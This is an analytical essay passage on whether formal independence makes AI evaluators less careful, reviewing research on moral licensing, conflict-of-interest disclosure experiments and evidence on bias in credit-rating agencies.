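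Psychologists have proposed two ways a good record might loosen care. In the first, good behaviour gives people moral credentials, which change how their later behaviour looks to others and to themselves. For example, someone who has just hired a Black woman can prefer a White man for the next job and attribute the choice to the job's requirements. In the second, good behaviour earns people moral credits, which they can use up by behaving badly. They may know that what they are about to do is wrong but feel that their earlier good behaviour makes up for it.

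For AI evaluators, the two routes lead to different predictions. An evaluator with credentials might explain away a worrying result and see this as a technical judgement, since everyone knows she has no stake in the company. This fits the hypothesis well. An evaluator with credits might go easy on a company in the autumn because she was hard on it in the spring. If she knows she is being lenient, she is not overconfident in her own neutrality, so the credits route counts as deliberate favouritism, which the hypothesis doesn't cover.

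Monin and Miller's results do not show that credentials caused the effect. Xiao and colleagues planned a large online replication of the two-job experiment, and Chambers approved the plan in 2023, before any data existed. A reviewer, Ethan Meyers, objected that the original experiment recorded only which candidates people preferred, not whether the first choice had changed how they saw the second. In response, Xiao and colleagues proposed asking participants whether such choices were prejudiced.

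The plan also includes a test of whether credentials carry over from one kind of prejudice to another, for example whether proof of not being sexist would excuse a racist choice. If credentials work only within their own domain, proof of clean finances shouldn't make an AI evaluator less careful about the influence of friendships, reputation or access.

### A shrinking effect

Psychologists disagree about how large the moral licensing effect is and whether it exists outside certain conditions. They usually measure it with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages, expressed in standard deviations. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

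*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect size of 0.31. The studies averaged only about 81 participants each, while a simple two-group experiment needs about 330 in total for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Small studies that reach statistical significance tend to be those that overestimated the effect by chance, so if journals prefer significant results, the published average will be too high. Blanken and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

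Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct this inflation with two statistical methods. The first extrapolates from how effects shrink as studies become more precise to a study with no sampling error, and gave −0.05, or no effect. The second estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published and adjusts for the missing ones, and gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott warn that the first figure may be too low and the second too high, so the true average seems likely to lie between them.

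Replications also suggest a small average effect. When several laboratories jointly repeated one of Monin and Miller's experiments in the Many Labs project, they found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original, as Ferguson and colleagues recount. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues repeated a broader sample, chosen at random from published experiments that could run online, with two and a half times as many participants. Of the original findings, 73 per cent had shown licensing. Of the repeats, 8 per cent did, 72 per cent showed no effect, and 20 per cent showed the opposite, with people behaving better after a good deed.

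Psychologists call that opposite pattern moral consistency. Ferguson and colleagues also found it in a larger meta-analysis of 217 effects from 31,242 people. Earlier reviews had counted only studies whose authors expected licensing, but Ferguson and colleagues added studies whose authors expected consistency. Many of these tested the "foot in the door" technique, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a bigger one. For charitable requests of that kind, the first good deed reliably led to more good deeds, with an effect of 0.44. Licensing was reliable only when researchers measured bad behaviour, such as cheating (an effect of 0.25), and not when they measured whether people did less good, such as giving less to charity.

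It is not obvious whether a careless evaluator is doing something bad, such as knowingly inflating a score, or doing less of something good, such as deciding not to spend another evening rechecking a result she likes. A loss of vigilance would usually take the second form, which therefore matters most for the hypothesis, but on Ferguson and colleagues' results it is also where licensing is least dependable. There is also reason to expect consistency. An evaluator who has publicly signed up to a standard of independence has agreed to a first request, and may find it harder to refuse the next one, such as letting a sceptic review her draft.

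### Licensing in front of an audience

*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful result for AI evaluation. It combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared those in which participants were observed with those in which they weren't. The licensing effect was 0.65 when people were observed and 0.13 when they weren't. After correction for publication bias, these fell to 0.51 and −0.01. The corrected data for observed people were about nine times as likely if licensing occurs as if it doesn't, while the corrected data for unobserved people were about nine times as likely if it doesn't occur as if it does.

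This would explain why Donnelly and colleagues found so little, since all of their repeats ran online, where participants are usually alone. It also suggests that people use a good deed mainly to protect themselves from what others might think, though Rotella and colleagues call the evidence on private motives inconclusive. The 115 experiments were not randomly assigned to be observed or unobserved, so the two sets may differ in other ways. Contrary to one of Rotella and colleagues' predictions, licensing was no weaker when the later behaviour was unambiguous. That is a little surprising if credentials work by letting people put an innocent interpretation on what they do.

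The hypothesis now looks weak for decisions that nobody else sees, at least as far as it rests on moral licensing. Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether to rerun a test whose result makes the model look safe, and nobody will ever know what she decided. In the experiments most like this, a good record made no difference on average.

Her published report, by contrast, has readers who know that her organisation counts as independent. If she calls a model safe, few of them will accuse her of selling out. A consultancy on the company's payroll would expect that accusation, and might run extra tests before publishing the same conclusion. So formal independence could reduce vigilance by removing the fear of looking biased, even without the hypothesis's first link, in which the evaluator comes to feel more objective.

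There are two reasons to doubt this public version. First, an evaluator with a reputation for independence has more to lose if someone later shows that she was too lenient, and unlike most participants in an experiment, she has to face the same readers next year. Second, if she consciously relies on her reputation to get away with a soft report, that is favouritism again. The public version supports the hypothesis only if the lack of suspicion makes her check less without her noticing.

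An experiment could separate the two versions by varying whether evaluators learn that they meet a standard of independence, and whether the readers of their reports learn it too. All evaluators would have the same prospect of being invited back, and the researchers would count how many welcome and unwelcome results each one rechecked. If knowing about the label is enough to loosen care, evaluators who know should recheck fewer welcome results even when their readers don't know. If the label works through reputation, the drop should appear only when the readers know as well.

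### A status is not a deed

In licensing experiments, participants usually start by doing something, or by imagining or remembering doing it, such as rejecting a sexist statement or helping a stranger. Formal independence is a status, and many people who have it did nothing to earn it. A researcher who joins an evaluation nonprofit this year, for example, did not help decide who would own it or whose money it would refuse.

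Some evaluators have made real sacrifices, as METR's people did when they worked at Anthropic without a fee, but it isn't clear that a sacrifice makes licensing more likely. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which good deeds led to licensing when they required no sacrifice and to consistency when they did. In another study they cite, thinking about concrete actions led to licensing, while thinking about abstract traits led to consistency. These results suggest that an evaluator should become more careful if she has given up a fee or if she thinks of independence as part of who she is. Sah's argument implies the opposite about an evaluator who thinks of independence that way. Neither prediction is safe to rely on, because researchers don't understand well when licensing gives way to consistency, according to Donnelly and colleagues.

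Some evidence suggests that people can borrow a good record from others. Donnelly and colleagues mention a 2010 experiment in which participants licensed themselves after a close friend, rather than they, had chosen a minority candidate. The new researcher at the nonprofit might borrow her employer's independence in the same way. Castilla and Benard's managers had done even less, since they only ticked a list of values that their imaginary company had written. That makes these experiments a better guide to AI evaluators than most research on licensing, even though the best-controlled of the three was too small to be conclusive.

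## What disclosing a conflict does to the discloser and the audience

AEF-1 and the open letter on embedded evaluators both ask evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. The usual reasoning is that readers can then allow for a conflict, and that evaluators who know this will be more careful. In experiments, disclosure has sometimes backfired on both counts and sometimes worked well. These results bear most directly on the part of the hypothesis's fourth link that concerns the audience. They are less relevant to the second link, because most of them concern people who admit to a conflict, while a formally independent evaluator usually declares none.

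### The coin-jar experiment

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students either estimate the value of six jars of coins or advise the estimators. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Cain's doctoral thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results.

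Estimators earned up to $5 per jar for accuracy, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, and their estimators knew it. The other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more, up to $5.50, the further their estimator overshot the jar's value. Half of these advisers' estimators read, in large bold type under the suggestion, that the adviser's pay depended on how high their estimate was, while the other half read nothing about it. All advisers also wrote down their own private estimate of the jar's value, with a bonus for accuracy.

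| Average, in dollars | Paid for accuracy | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per jar | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.86 |

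Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict strayed from the advice by only about $2.50 more than those who didn't. They made larger errors and earned about a fifth less. The increase in error was clearly statistically significant, but the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.052 for estimators and 0.07 for advisers).

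This result is a little awkward to interpret because the jars held $18.16 on average and most people guessed too low, so inflated advice sometimes moved estimates closer to the truth. The average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right, even though individual estimates were less accurate.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, avoided the problem by using house prices. According to Cain's thesis, 261 people estimated or advised on the sale prices of four real houses in Pittsburgh, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Conflicted advisers suggested prices $31,351 above their private estimates when they did not disclose their pay, and $51,562 above when they had to disclose it by hand. Estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, and this time discounting tended to help them. They still earned only $0.87 per house, compared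 with $1.37 without disclosure.

In both experiments, disclosure changed what advisers told other people but made almost no difference to what they privately believed. An AI evaluator who behaved like this would be showing deliberate favouritism, so the backfire effect supports the hypothesis less than it first appears to.

### Exaggeration or licence

Advisers might inflate their advice after disclosing a conflict for two reasons. One is strategic exaggeration, in which they expect the audience to discount what they say and overstate it to compensate. The other is a form of moral licensing, in which misleading the audience feels fairer because it has been warned.

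The coin-jar results fit both explanations. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, point out that exaggeration alone doesn't explain them well. If more biased advice pays better, a purely selfish adviser would have given it even without disclosure. Something must have restrained the advisers. Conscience is an obvious candidate, though they may also have worried that an extreme suggestion would look suspicious.

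Two smaller studies in the 2011 paper examined the explanations separately. Loewenstein and colleagues describe the evidence for exaggeration as mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they thought a forewarned audience would dismiss anything too extreme. The evidence for licence was stronger, since participants judged deliberately misleading advice to be less unethical if disclosure came first. Both motives seem to exist, but the studies don't show how much of the extra $4 in the coin-jar experiment came from each, and people who judge misleading advice to be less wrong won't necessarily give it.

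*Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports an experiment in which disclosure made no difference overall. To separate strategic reactions from moral ones, the experiment measured how advisers expected their audience to react. The advisers didn't expect a drastic reaction, and they found deception no more acceptable with disclosure than without it.

For the hypothesis, licence is the more interesting explanation because it could work without anyone noticing. An evaluator who has disclosed her ties to an AI company in her report may feel that readers know to be careful, and so spend less time questioning a convenient result. However, none of these experiments measured how carefully advisers checked their own work.

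A more recent argument relies on the adviser's reputation rather than conscience. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models a panel of named experts who each report on a risk. Every expert has a leaning, such as a tie to a sponsor, and suffers a private loss for reporting against it. When the truth comes out, readers revise their opinion of each expert's ability. An expert whose evidence contradicts her leaning must therefore weigh that loss against the likely gain to her reputation.

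If readers know an expert's leaning, they can attribute a report that follows it to bias and think no less of her ability. This excuse reduces her incentive to follow the evidence. Lukyanov and Salakhov compare three options: naming each expert's leaning, keeping all leanings secret, and publishing only the number of experts who lean each way once the reports are sealed. For a very large panel whose members almost always follow their leanings, the reputational reward for following the evidence is four times as large under secrecy as under naming, and five times as large as under naming when only the count is public. For any given set of reports, readers can learn as much about the risk from the count as from the names.

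These ratios come from a mathematical limit, not from observing experts. The count also works only if outsiders can't already tell which way each expert leans, and AI evaluation has few organisations, whose ties are often public. The main results also assume that the truth eventually comes out, which may not happen when an evaluator judges that a model was probably safe. But the excuse is plausible in a small field, so an evaluator known to have no conflict should be under more pressure to get things right, because nobody will blame her mistakes on a sponsor.

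### What the audience does with a disclosure

To discount advice correctly, a reader has to know how far the conflict moved it. Even a plain warning may not be enough, because people's estimates drift towards whatever number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from a person trying to make them answer too high or too low, while others read that it was random or that its source might have had an unspecified motive. The figures strongly affected the students' answers, but what they read about the source made no significant difference.

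Readers of an evaluation face a harder version of this task. If an evaluator calls the risk from a model "low" and discloses that she hopes to test the company's next model, readers can't tell from the disclosure whether to read "low" as "moderate" or accept it as written.

People may also follow advice they distrust. In the first experiment in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh played advisers or choosers. Choosers picked one of two dice to roll for prizes. Die A had much better prizes, and 98 per cent of people in a pretest preferred it. Conflicted advisers got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked die B. When these advisers recommended B without disclosing their interest, 53 per cent of choosers picked it. Disclosure raised that to 81 per cent, although choosers trusted the advice less.

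Sah and colleagues explain this as social pressure. Once both people know what the adviser stands to gain, turning down her advice means openly denying her that gain. It can also look like an accusation. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found that people worry about seeming to accuse the adviser when the conflict is financial and when it is not. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, describes a field test of the social pressure explanation on a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut. Passengers who had filled in a survey could take $5 or enter a lottery worth less on average. The lottery was chosen by 8 per cent when the man running the survey made no recommendation, 20 per cent when he recommended it, and 42 per cent when he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it.

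Most readers of an AI evaluation will never meet the evaluator, so they should feel little of this pressure. Company directors and officials who hear her findings in person might feel more, particularly if they expect to work with her again. The pressure also eases when someone else discloses the conflict, or when the adviser is absent as people decide. In later dice experiments, compliance was 84 per cent when advisers disclosed the conflict themselves and 52 per cent when choosers learned of it from a third party. Compliance fell from 88 to 50 per cent when choosers could change their minds after the adviser had left.

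Readers can also take a disclosure as a sign of expertise. Sah and colleagues studied over 250 consultations in which men learned that they had early prostate cancer, for which surgery and radiation give similar results. Some surgeons volunteered that, as surgeons, they were biased towards surgery. Seventy-one per cent of their patients had surgery, compared with 26 per cent of the other surgeons' patients. The surgeons who admitted to a bias may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also showed about 450 men videos of an actor playing a surgeon. Adding the admission raised the share choosing surgery from 65 to 74 per cent and increased the men's trust in the surgeon's expertise.

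The surgeon finding probably carries over to AI evaluation better than the dice finding does. An evaluator who writes "We spent eleven weeks inside the company" is disclosing a tie, but most readers will take it as a credential. They would be partly right, as would the patients, since a surgeon does know more about surgery. But readers may give the evaluator credit for the knowledge and forget to allow for the tie.

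Readers can also overreact to a disclosure. Sah's review describes a "disclosure penalty", which *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) examined in cases where the advice was good. Readers who penalise an honest evaluator for disclosing a tie lose valuable information and give the next evaluator a reason to hide theirs.

### When disclosure improves advice

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers can refuse a conflict of interest, which the coin-jar advisers couldn't do. Advisers learned exactly how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and advised people who could see only a corner of it. In the first experiment, all 97 advisers earned money if their advisee guessed too high, and disclosure backfired again. Their suggestions averaged 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 without it.

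In the second experiment, 101 advisers could choose between earning up to $10 for an overestimate and $5 for an accurate answer. Of those who didn't have to disclose their choice, 63 per cent took the conflicted deal, compared with 33 per cent of those who had to. Average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure but only 8 too high with it, and the share of advisees who got the answer right rose from 14 to 35 per cent. Advisers who took the conflicted deal and disclosed it were no more biased than those who took it secretly. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that disclosure makes advisers feel licensed to give biased advice only when they can tell themselves the conflict was unavoidable.

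A third experiment, with 248 advisers, gave similar results. Without disclosure, 39 per cent took the conflicted deal, compared with 16 per cent when disclosure was compulsory and 24 per cent when it was voluntary. Field evidence is consistent with this but less conclusive. Sah and Loewenstein note that drug companies' marketing spending in the District of Columbia, including gifts to doctors, fell between 2007 and 2010 after disclosure became compulsory, but they can't tell whether doctors or companies were responsible.

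Disclosure can also help when the conflict is unavoidable, if advisers see their job as putting clients first. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that after disclosure, people playing financial advisers tended to give more biased advice, while people playing medical advisers tended to give less biased advice. Real professionals in both fields typically became less biased. Sah's explanation is that disclosing a conflict reminds people of what others expect from someone in their position. Students guessing at coins have no professional norms to be reminded of, so this explanation would not apply to them.

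This suggests that AI evaluators, who are professionals and mostly see their work as a service to the public, may not behave like the coin-jar advisers. But AI evaluation is a young field, and its expectations about ties to companies are less settled than a doctor's duty to a patient.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the favourable results. First, *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Second, Sah and Loewenstein's advisers knew the exact number of dots, so they could foresee that the conflicted deal would tempt them to lie. An evaluator with ambiguous evidence may expect to stay fair under any deal, and so see less reason to refuse a conflicted one.

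The other reason concerns reputation, which ought to make disclosure less necessary. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports laboratory experiments in which advisers built reputations that clients used to choose whom to consult. The advisers showed little self-serving bias until the researchers introduced disclosure, which brought the bias back in a form that clients found hard to detect. This result is uncomfortable for AI evaluators, who care a great deal about their reputations, but it is hard to reconcile with Sah's findings about professionals.

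Field studies of disclosure have mostly looked at the audience. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and Robertson (2021) ran a randomised experiment with 1,903 patients, measuring their attendance, trust and knowledge of doctors' ties to industry. An experiment like this doesn't show whether disclosure changed the doctors' advice.

### Declaring that there is no conflict

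A formally independent evaluator can make a true declaration and still have a residual conflict. No experiment found so far directly tests this kind of declaration.

Two experiments included declarations by people who had no conflict of interest. In the house-price study, 23 advisers who earned money for accuracy told their estimators so in writing, while 26 with the same pay wrote nothing. The two groups' average suggestions differed by only about $300, and estimators earned $1.86 per house in both. The declaration didn't make the advisers less careful or noticeably more trusted. But these advisers wanted their estimators to be right, so even a careless one had no reason to skew suggestions up or down.

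In the voluntary group of Sah and Loewenstein's third experiment, all 65 advisers who refused the conflicted deal chose to tell their advisees that they had refused it. Their advice was almost perfectly accurate on average, so it deserved the extra trust it received. Advisees rated their trust in it at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.51 when advisers had refused the deal but had no way to say so.

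If an adviser has a residual conflict, the audience reads the same reassuring sentence and will probably trust her just as much. In the toy model, the evaluator's verdict is 1.6 points too favourable. A reader who knows about her ties might take off a point and be 0.6 points out, while a reader who believes she has none will take off nothing.

The effect on the evaluator herself is harder to predict. She has no reason to exaggerate, because she doesn't expect readers to discount her report, and she can't tell herself that they were warned, since she has just reassured them. If Sah is right about norms, signing the declaration might even remind her to be careful. But *"I'm Just Being Honest"* (Levine and Munguia Gomez, 2020) reports five experiments in which people were more willing to act selfishly, and to justify it, when selfishness went together with honesty. A true statement that she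 holds no shares might similarly make an evaluator more comfortable with a verdict that happens to suit her. Applying experiments on economic games and advice to evaluators is a big stretch, though, and overall the research on disclosure gives more reason to worry about readers being too trusting than about evaluators being careless.

A clean declaration can also mislead readers about why an organisation has nothing to declare. Cain warns in a thesis that compulsory disclosure can lead advisers to avoid the technical conditions that trigger it, even at some disadvantage to themselves. If a checklist asked only about fees, an evaluator could accept free computing power instead of a fee and have nothing to declare, though she would have much the same reason to be grateful.

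### When an AI evaluator's disclosure should help or harm

Compulsory disclosure should help most with ties that an evaluator can give up, such as shares or paid consulting, because she may prefer dropping them to explaining them. Her dependence on the company for access would remain after disclosure, as the conflict did in the first dot experiment. Whether disclosing it makes her report more biased probably depends on how her organisation responds. Disclosure should reduce bias if it prompts colleagues to look harder at findings the company will like, but it is more likely to license bias if the organisation treats a completed form as settling the matter.

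Readers need something to compare the report with. In another of their 2011 studies, Cain and colleagues found that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had unconflicted advice. Loewenstein and colleagues add that this worked only under near-perfect conditions, in which people received both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. AI evaluation rarely offers such a comparison, because evaluators with deep access depend on the company for it and everyone else sees much less.

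Having a third party publish the conflicts may help, at least for people who deal with the evaluator in person. But that party needs to be disinterested. Bruton and Sacco found experimentally that people who review others' declarations of financial conflicts tend to be influenced by their own interests or those of their institutions. A body made up of evaluators could be too lenient about its members' declarations, and a company that wants a credible report has little reason to question the declarations of its evaluator.

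The wording of a declaration matters most when some ties remain. An evaluator who writes only that she is independent invites readers to assume that nothing could have influenced her. If she writes that she holds no shares and took no fee, but needs the company's permission to test its next model, readers will know they have a reason to discount her verdict, though they may still not know by how much.

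## Repeat business and next jobs in credit ratings

Credit ratings offer a longer and more realistic test than experiments with coin jars. Rating agencies judge the same clients for years, under formal rules meant to keep the clients' payments from influencing the ratings. Researchers can then check those ratings against later downgrades and defaults. This evidence bears mainly on the hypothesis's third link, in which conflicts that the rules leave in place sway the verdict. The statistical studies did not measure whether raters felt objective.

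### What the agencies kept apart

A credit rating is a grade that predicts how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. AAA is the highest grade, and anything below BBB− is "junk". By some accounts, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue about 98 per cent of all ratings, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

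Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings. Under the issuer-pays model that replaced this, the borrower pays the agency that rates its debt. Borrowers want high ratings because investors accept less interest on highly rated debt. An agency typically receives its full fee only if it issues the rating, so a borrower who dislikes a preliminary result can take the work to a competitor.

The agencies had policies meant to keep analysts out of fee negotiations, among other safeguards. Moody's (2007) listed its own in a confidential memo, which the Senate inquiry attributes to the company's chief credit officer. Committees assigned the ratings, published methods limited what a committee could do, and staff had a code of conduct. According to the memo, business pressure got past these safeguards because whole committees and departments could be susceptible to market-share targets, and the published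 methods left plenty of room for judgement. Moody's planned to stop anyone with a market-share target from chairing a rating committee, which implies that such people could chair one before.

An analyst who never discussed a fee could still know what losing a client would cost. Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director at Moody's, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that managers received emails about their department's market share and had to justify the deals they had missed. In one such email, from October 2007, the sender asked whether a fall to 94 per cent of deals was a reason for concern. At the time, Moody's was downgrading securities of the same type every day.

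Banks could also reject individual analysts. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst, testified that two banks had asked for someone else on future deals, and that a team leader at Goldman Sachs had done the same while praising his thoroughness. A senior manager confirmed that she had removed analysts after banks complained. She said she did it to protect the analysts from abuse, but could not recall banning an abusive banker instead.

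Clients could ignore the separation between fees and ratings even when an agency insisted on it. In June 2007 the bank Merrill Lynch agreed to pay Moody's a higher fee on the assumption that the two would "get to some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that its analysis should be independent of any fee discussion, but the same email exchange had covered both.

### When S&P began charging borrowers

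Moody's started charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. Both agencies rated the same bonds during those four years. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this difference to test how the source of payment affected the ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P changed who paid for them, after which the two no longer differed. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category. This reduced a borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with larger conflicts of interest, meaning those whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better rating.

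Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out changes in the economy that affected all ratings, but it doesn't show which agency was right, since S&P might have been too strict before 1974. Some later evidence favours agencies that investors pay. Efing and Hau cite a 2013 comparison by Cornaggia and Cornaggia in which the subscriber-funded agency Rapid Ratings was timelier and more accurate than Moody's. This is striking because subscriber-funded agencies don't get the private information and regular interviews that borrowers give to the agencies they pay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010).

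The 1974 switch also counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis. Before it, S&P was closer to formal independence from the borrowers it rated. If this had made its analysts so complacent that they did worse than analysts paid by borrowers, its ratings should have been at least as generous as Moody's, but they were stricter. However, this compares only two agencies, and the investors who paid S&P may have had their own reasons to prefer low ratings.

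### Adjusting the model's answer

The worst rating failures before the financial crisis involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools debts, such as mortgage bonds, and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first, so the top tranche can be much safer than the debts in the pool. The larger the share of the CDO that an agency will rate AAA, the more cheaply the issuer can raise money.

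An agency estimates the AAA share of a CDO with a computer model that simulates how many of the underlying debts might default together. Analysts can then adjust the result. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the model's results with the final AAA shares for 916 CDOs, using data from one of the top agencies. In an earlier version of the paper, Griffin and Tang (2009) found that 84 per cent of the adjustments increased the AAA share and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points.

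The agency's adjustments were largest where the model gave the smallest AAA shares. In the lowest fifth of CDOs by this measure, the AAA share averaged 42.6 per cent under the model, but the agency granted 69.4 per cent. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing to an already large share. Neither the manager's experience nor protections such as insurance explained this pattern.

The CDOs with larger upward adjustments later suffered worse downgrades than the others, which suggests that the adjustments didn't reflect something analysts knew and the model left out. The agency had also applied its standard for default risk loosely. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of CDOs rated AAA met only its standard for AA, the next grade down. After allowing for both the adjustments and the loose standard, Griffin and Tang found that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

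These figures don't show what the analysts were thinking. An analyst might have aimed for the AAA share that issuers expected in order to please them, or might have been so used to seeing 70 per cent that 43 per cent sincerely looked wrong, and searched for reasons to raise it. The loose default standard looks less like individual bias, since it applied to nearly every deal and most new deals began to meet the stated standard around one date. Management was probably responsible for that change.

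S&P's rating of a CDO called Vertical, in April 2007, shows how a single adjustment can happen. One layer of the deal was failing S&P's test by one basis point. An analyst told colleagues that a team member had "tried a lot of ways to have the model passed". After another day's work, the analyst reported that they had found a mistake in the model that was "more punitive than necessary", and that the deal now passed. The mistake may well have been real, but the team found it while looking for a way to pass the deal. Nothing in the emails quoted by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suggests that anyone looked as hard for mistakes in the deal's favour. By October, Moody's had downgraded all but one of Vertical's securities to junk.

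Issuers can also get inflated ratings from honest agencies. If three agencies make independent errors and the issuer publishes only the most generous rating, the published ratings will be too high on average. This practice, called ratings shopping, could also happen in AI evaluation if companies choose among evaluators after seeing how each one tends to report.

Shopping doesn't seem to be the whole explanation for CDOs, however. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If shopping were the whole explanation, the tranches with one rating should have defaulted more often, because a second agency had probably refused to rate them AAA. Agencies also adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which suggests they were adapting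 to what issuers could get elsewhere.

Staff at the same agency could reach different answers when their incentives differed. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared the department that rated new CDOs with the one that monitored them afterwards. The rating department made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs that benefited were more likely to be downgraded later. Both departments shared the agency's public reputation for independence, so that reputation can't explain the difference. Their financial incentives are a more likely cause.

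### Better ratings for regular customers

If repeat business influences ratings, an agency should rate issuers more generously when they bring it more work. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested this on 672 mortgage- and asset-backed deals, nearly all of them European, issued between 1999 and 2011. More than one agency often rated the same deal, so the sample contained 1,404 deal-agency pairs. For each pair, they measured how much business the issuer gave the agency in the twelve months around the deal.

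A big issuer might get better ratings because it puts together better deals. To account for this, Efing and Hau compared ratings given to the same issuer by agencies that received different amounts of its business. Bank of America, for instance, gave S&P 76 per cent more business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two agencies about the same amount. Efing and Hau also controlled for late payments on the underlying loans and for protections such as insurance.

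A one-standard-deviation increase in shared business was associated with a 41 per cent reduction in the extra interest that a deal's ratings implied. For an average deal, the reduction was only about 4 basis points, because most of the money was already in very highly rated tranches. All three agencies favoured their larger customers, and the effect was bigger for complex deals and during the 2004 to 2006 boom.

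The correlation doesn't show whether the business or the generous ratings came first, since issuers may have moved to agencies that were already generous to them. Efing and Hau also measured how favourably an agency treated some issuers relative to others, so an agency that was equally lenient to everyone would look unbiased.

They suggest two reasons why complex deals got larger favours. Outsiders find it harder to spot a generous rating on a complex deal, and careful analysis of one costs the agency more, so it may publish a favourable rating without doing that analysis. The second reason resembles the hypothesis that evaluators become less vigilant when they trust their own neutrality, but here the agency cuts effort to save money.

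### Working for the next employer

Investment banks often hire rating analysts, and an analyst who hopes for such a job may not want to displease a future employer. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. Before they changed jobs, these analysts gave their future employers inflated ratings, measured against those of other agencies. They did not inflate the ratings of the other companies they covered, so they had not simply become more optimistic.

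In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion. Kempf followed 245 Moody's analysts who worked on 24,406 ratings of mortgage-backed and similar securities between 2000 and 2009. Twenty-seven per cent of them later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals Moody's rated. Kempf measured accuracy by how much a rating later had to change, and a separate team at Moody's decided on those changes. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate were 78 per cent more likely to get such a job than colleagues rating similar products at the same time.

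The prospect of a bank job also seems to have made analysts work harder. Kempf found that analysts were more accurate when banks were hiring more, and when peers who started in the same year had left for banks. Accuracy improved by 38 to 44 per cent for each standard deviation increase in an analyst's chance of being hired. These estimates assume that the hiring booms and the departures affected accuracy only through job prospects.

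Both studies can be right because a bank can see an analyst's whole record, but only some of her ratings affect that bank. Accuracy makes her attractive to every employer, while leniency helps only with the bank that benefits from it. Kempf did find that analysts who were optimistic about one bank's deals were more likely to be hired by that bank. ProMarket reports that in their last year at Moody's, departing analysts became less accurate about their future employer's securities, but those securities were a small fraction of their work. In an earlier version of the study, Kempf (2017) calculated that analysts were almost four times more likely to be hired in the near future by a bank they weren't rating than by one they were.

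Neither study shows that the lenient analysts were trading favours. An analyst who admires a bank may rate it generously and also want to work there, without noticing a connection between the two.

Kempf's reassuring finding depends on conditions that AI evaluation mostly lacks. There are only a few frontier AI companies, so an evaluator who moves to one has quite possibly assessed it. Employers also find it harder to tell which evaluators were accurate. A wrong AAA rating usually leads to a downgrade, but if an evaluator says a model poses little risk and nothing goes wrong, she may have been right or the company may have been lucky.

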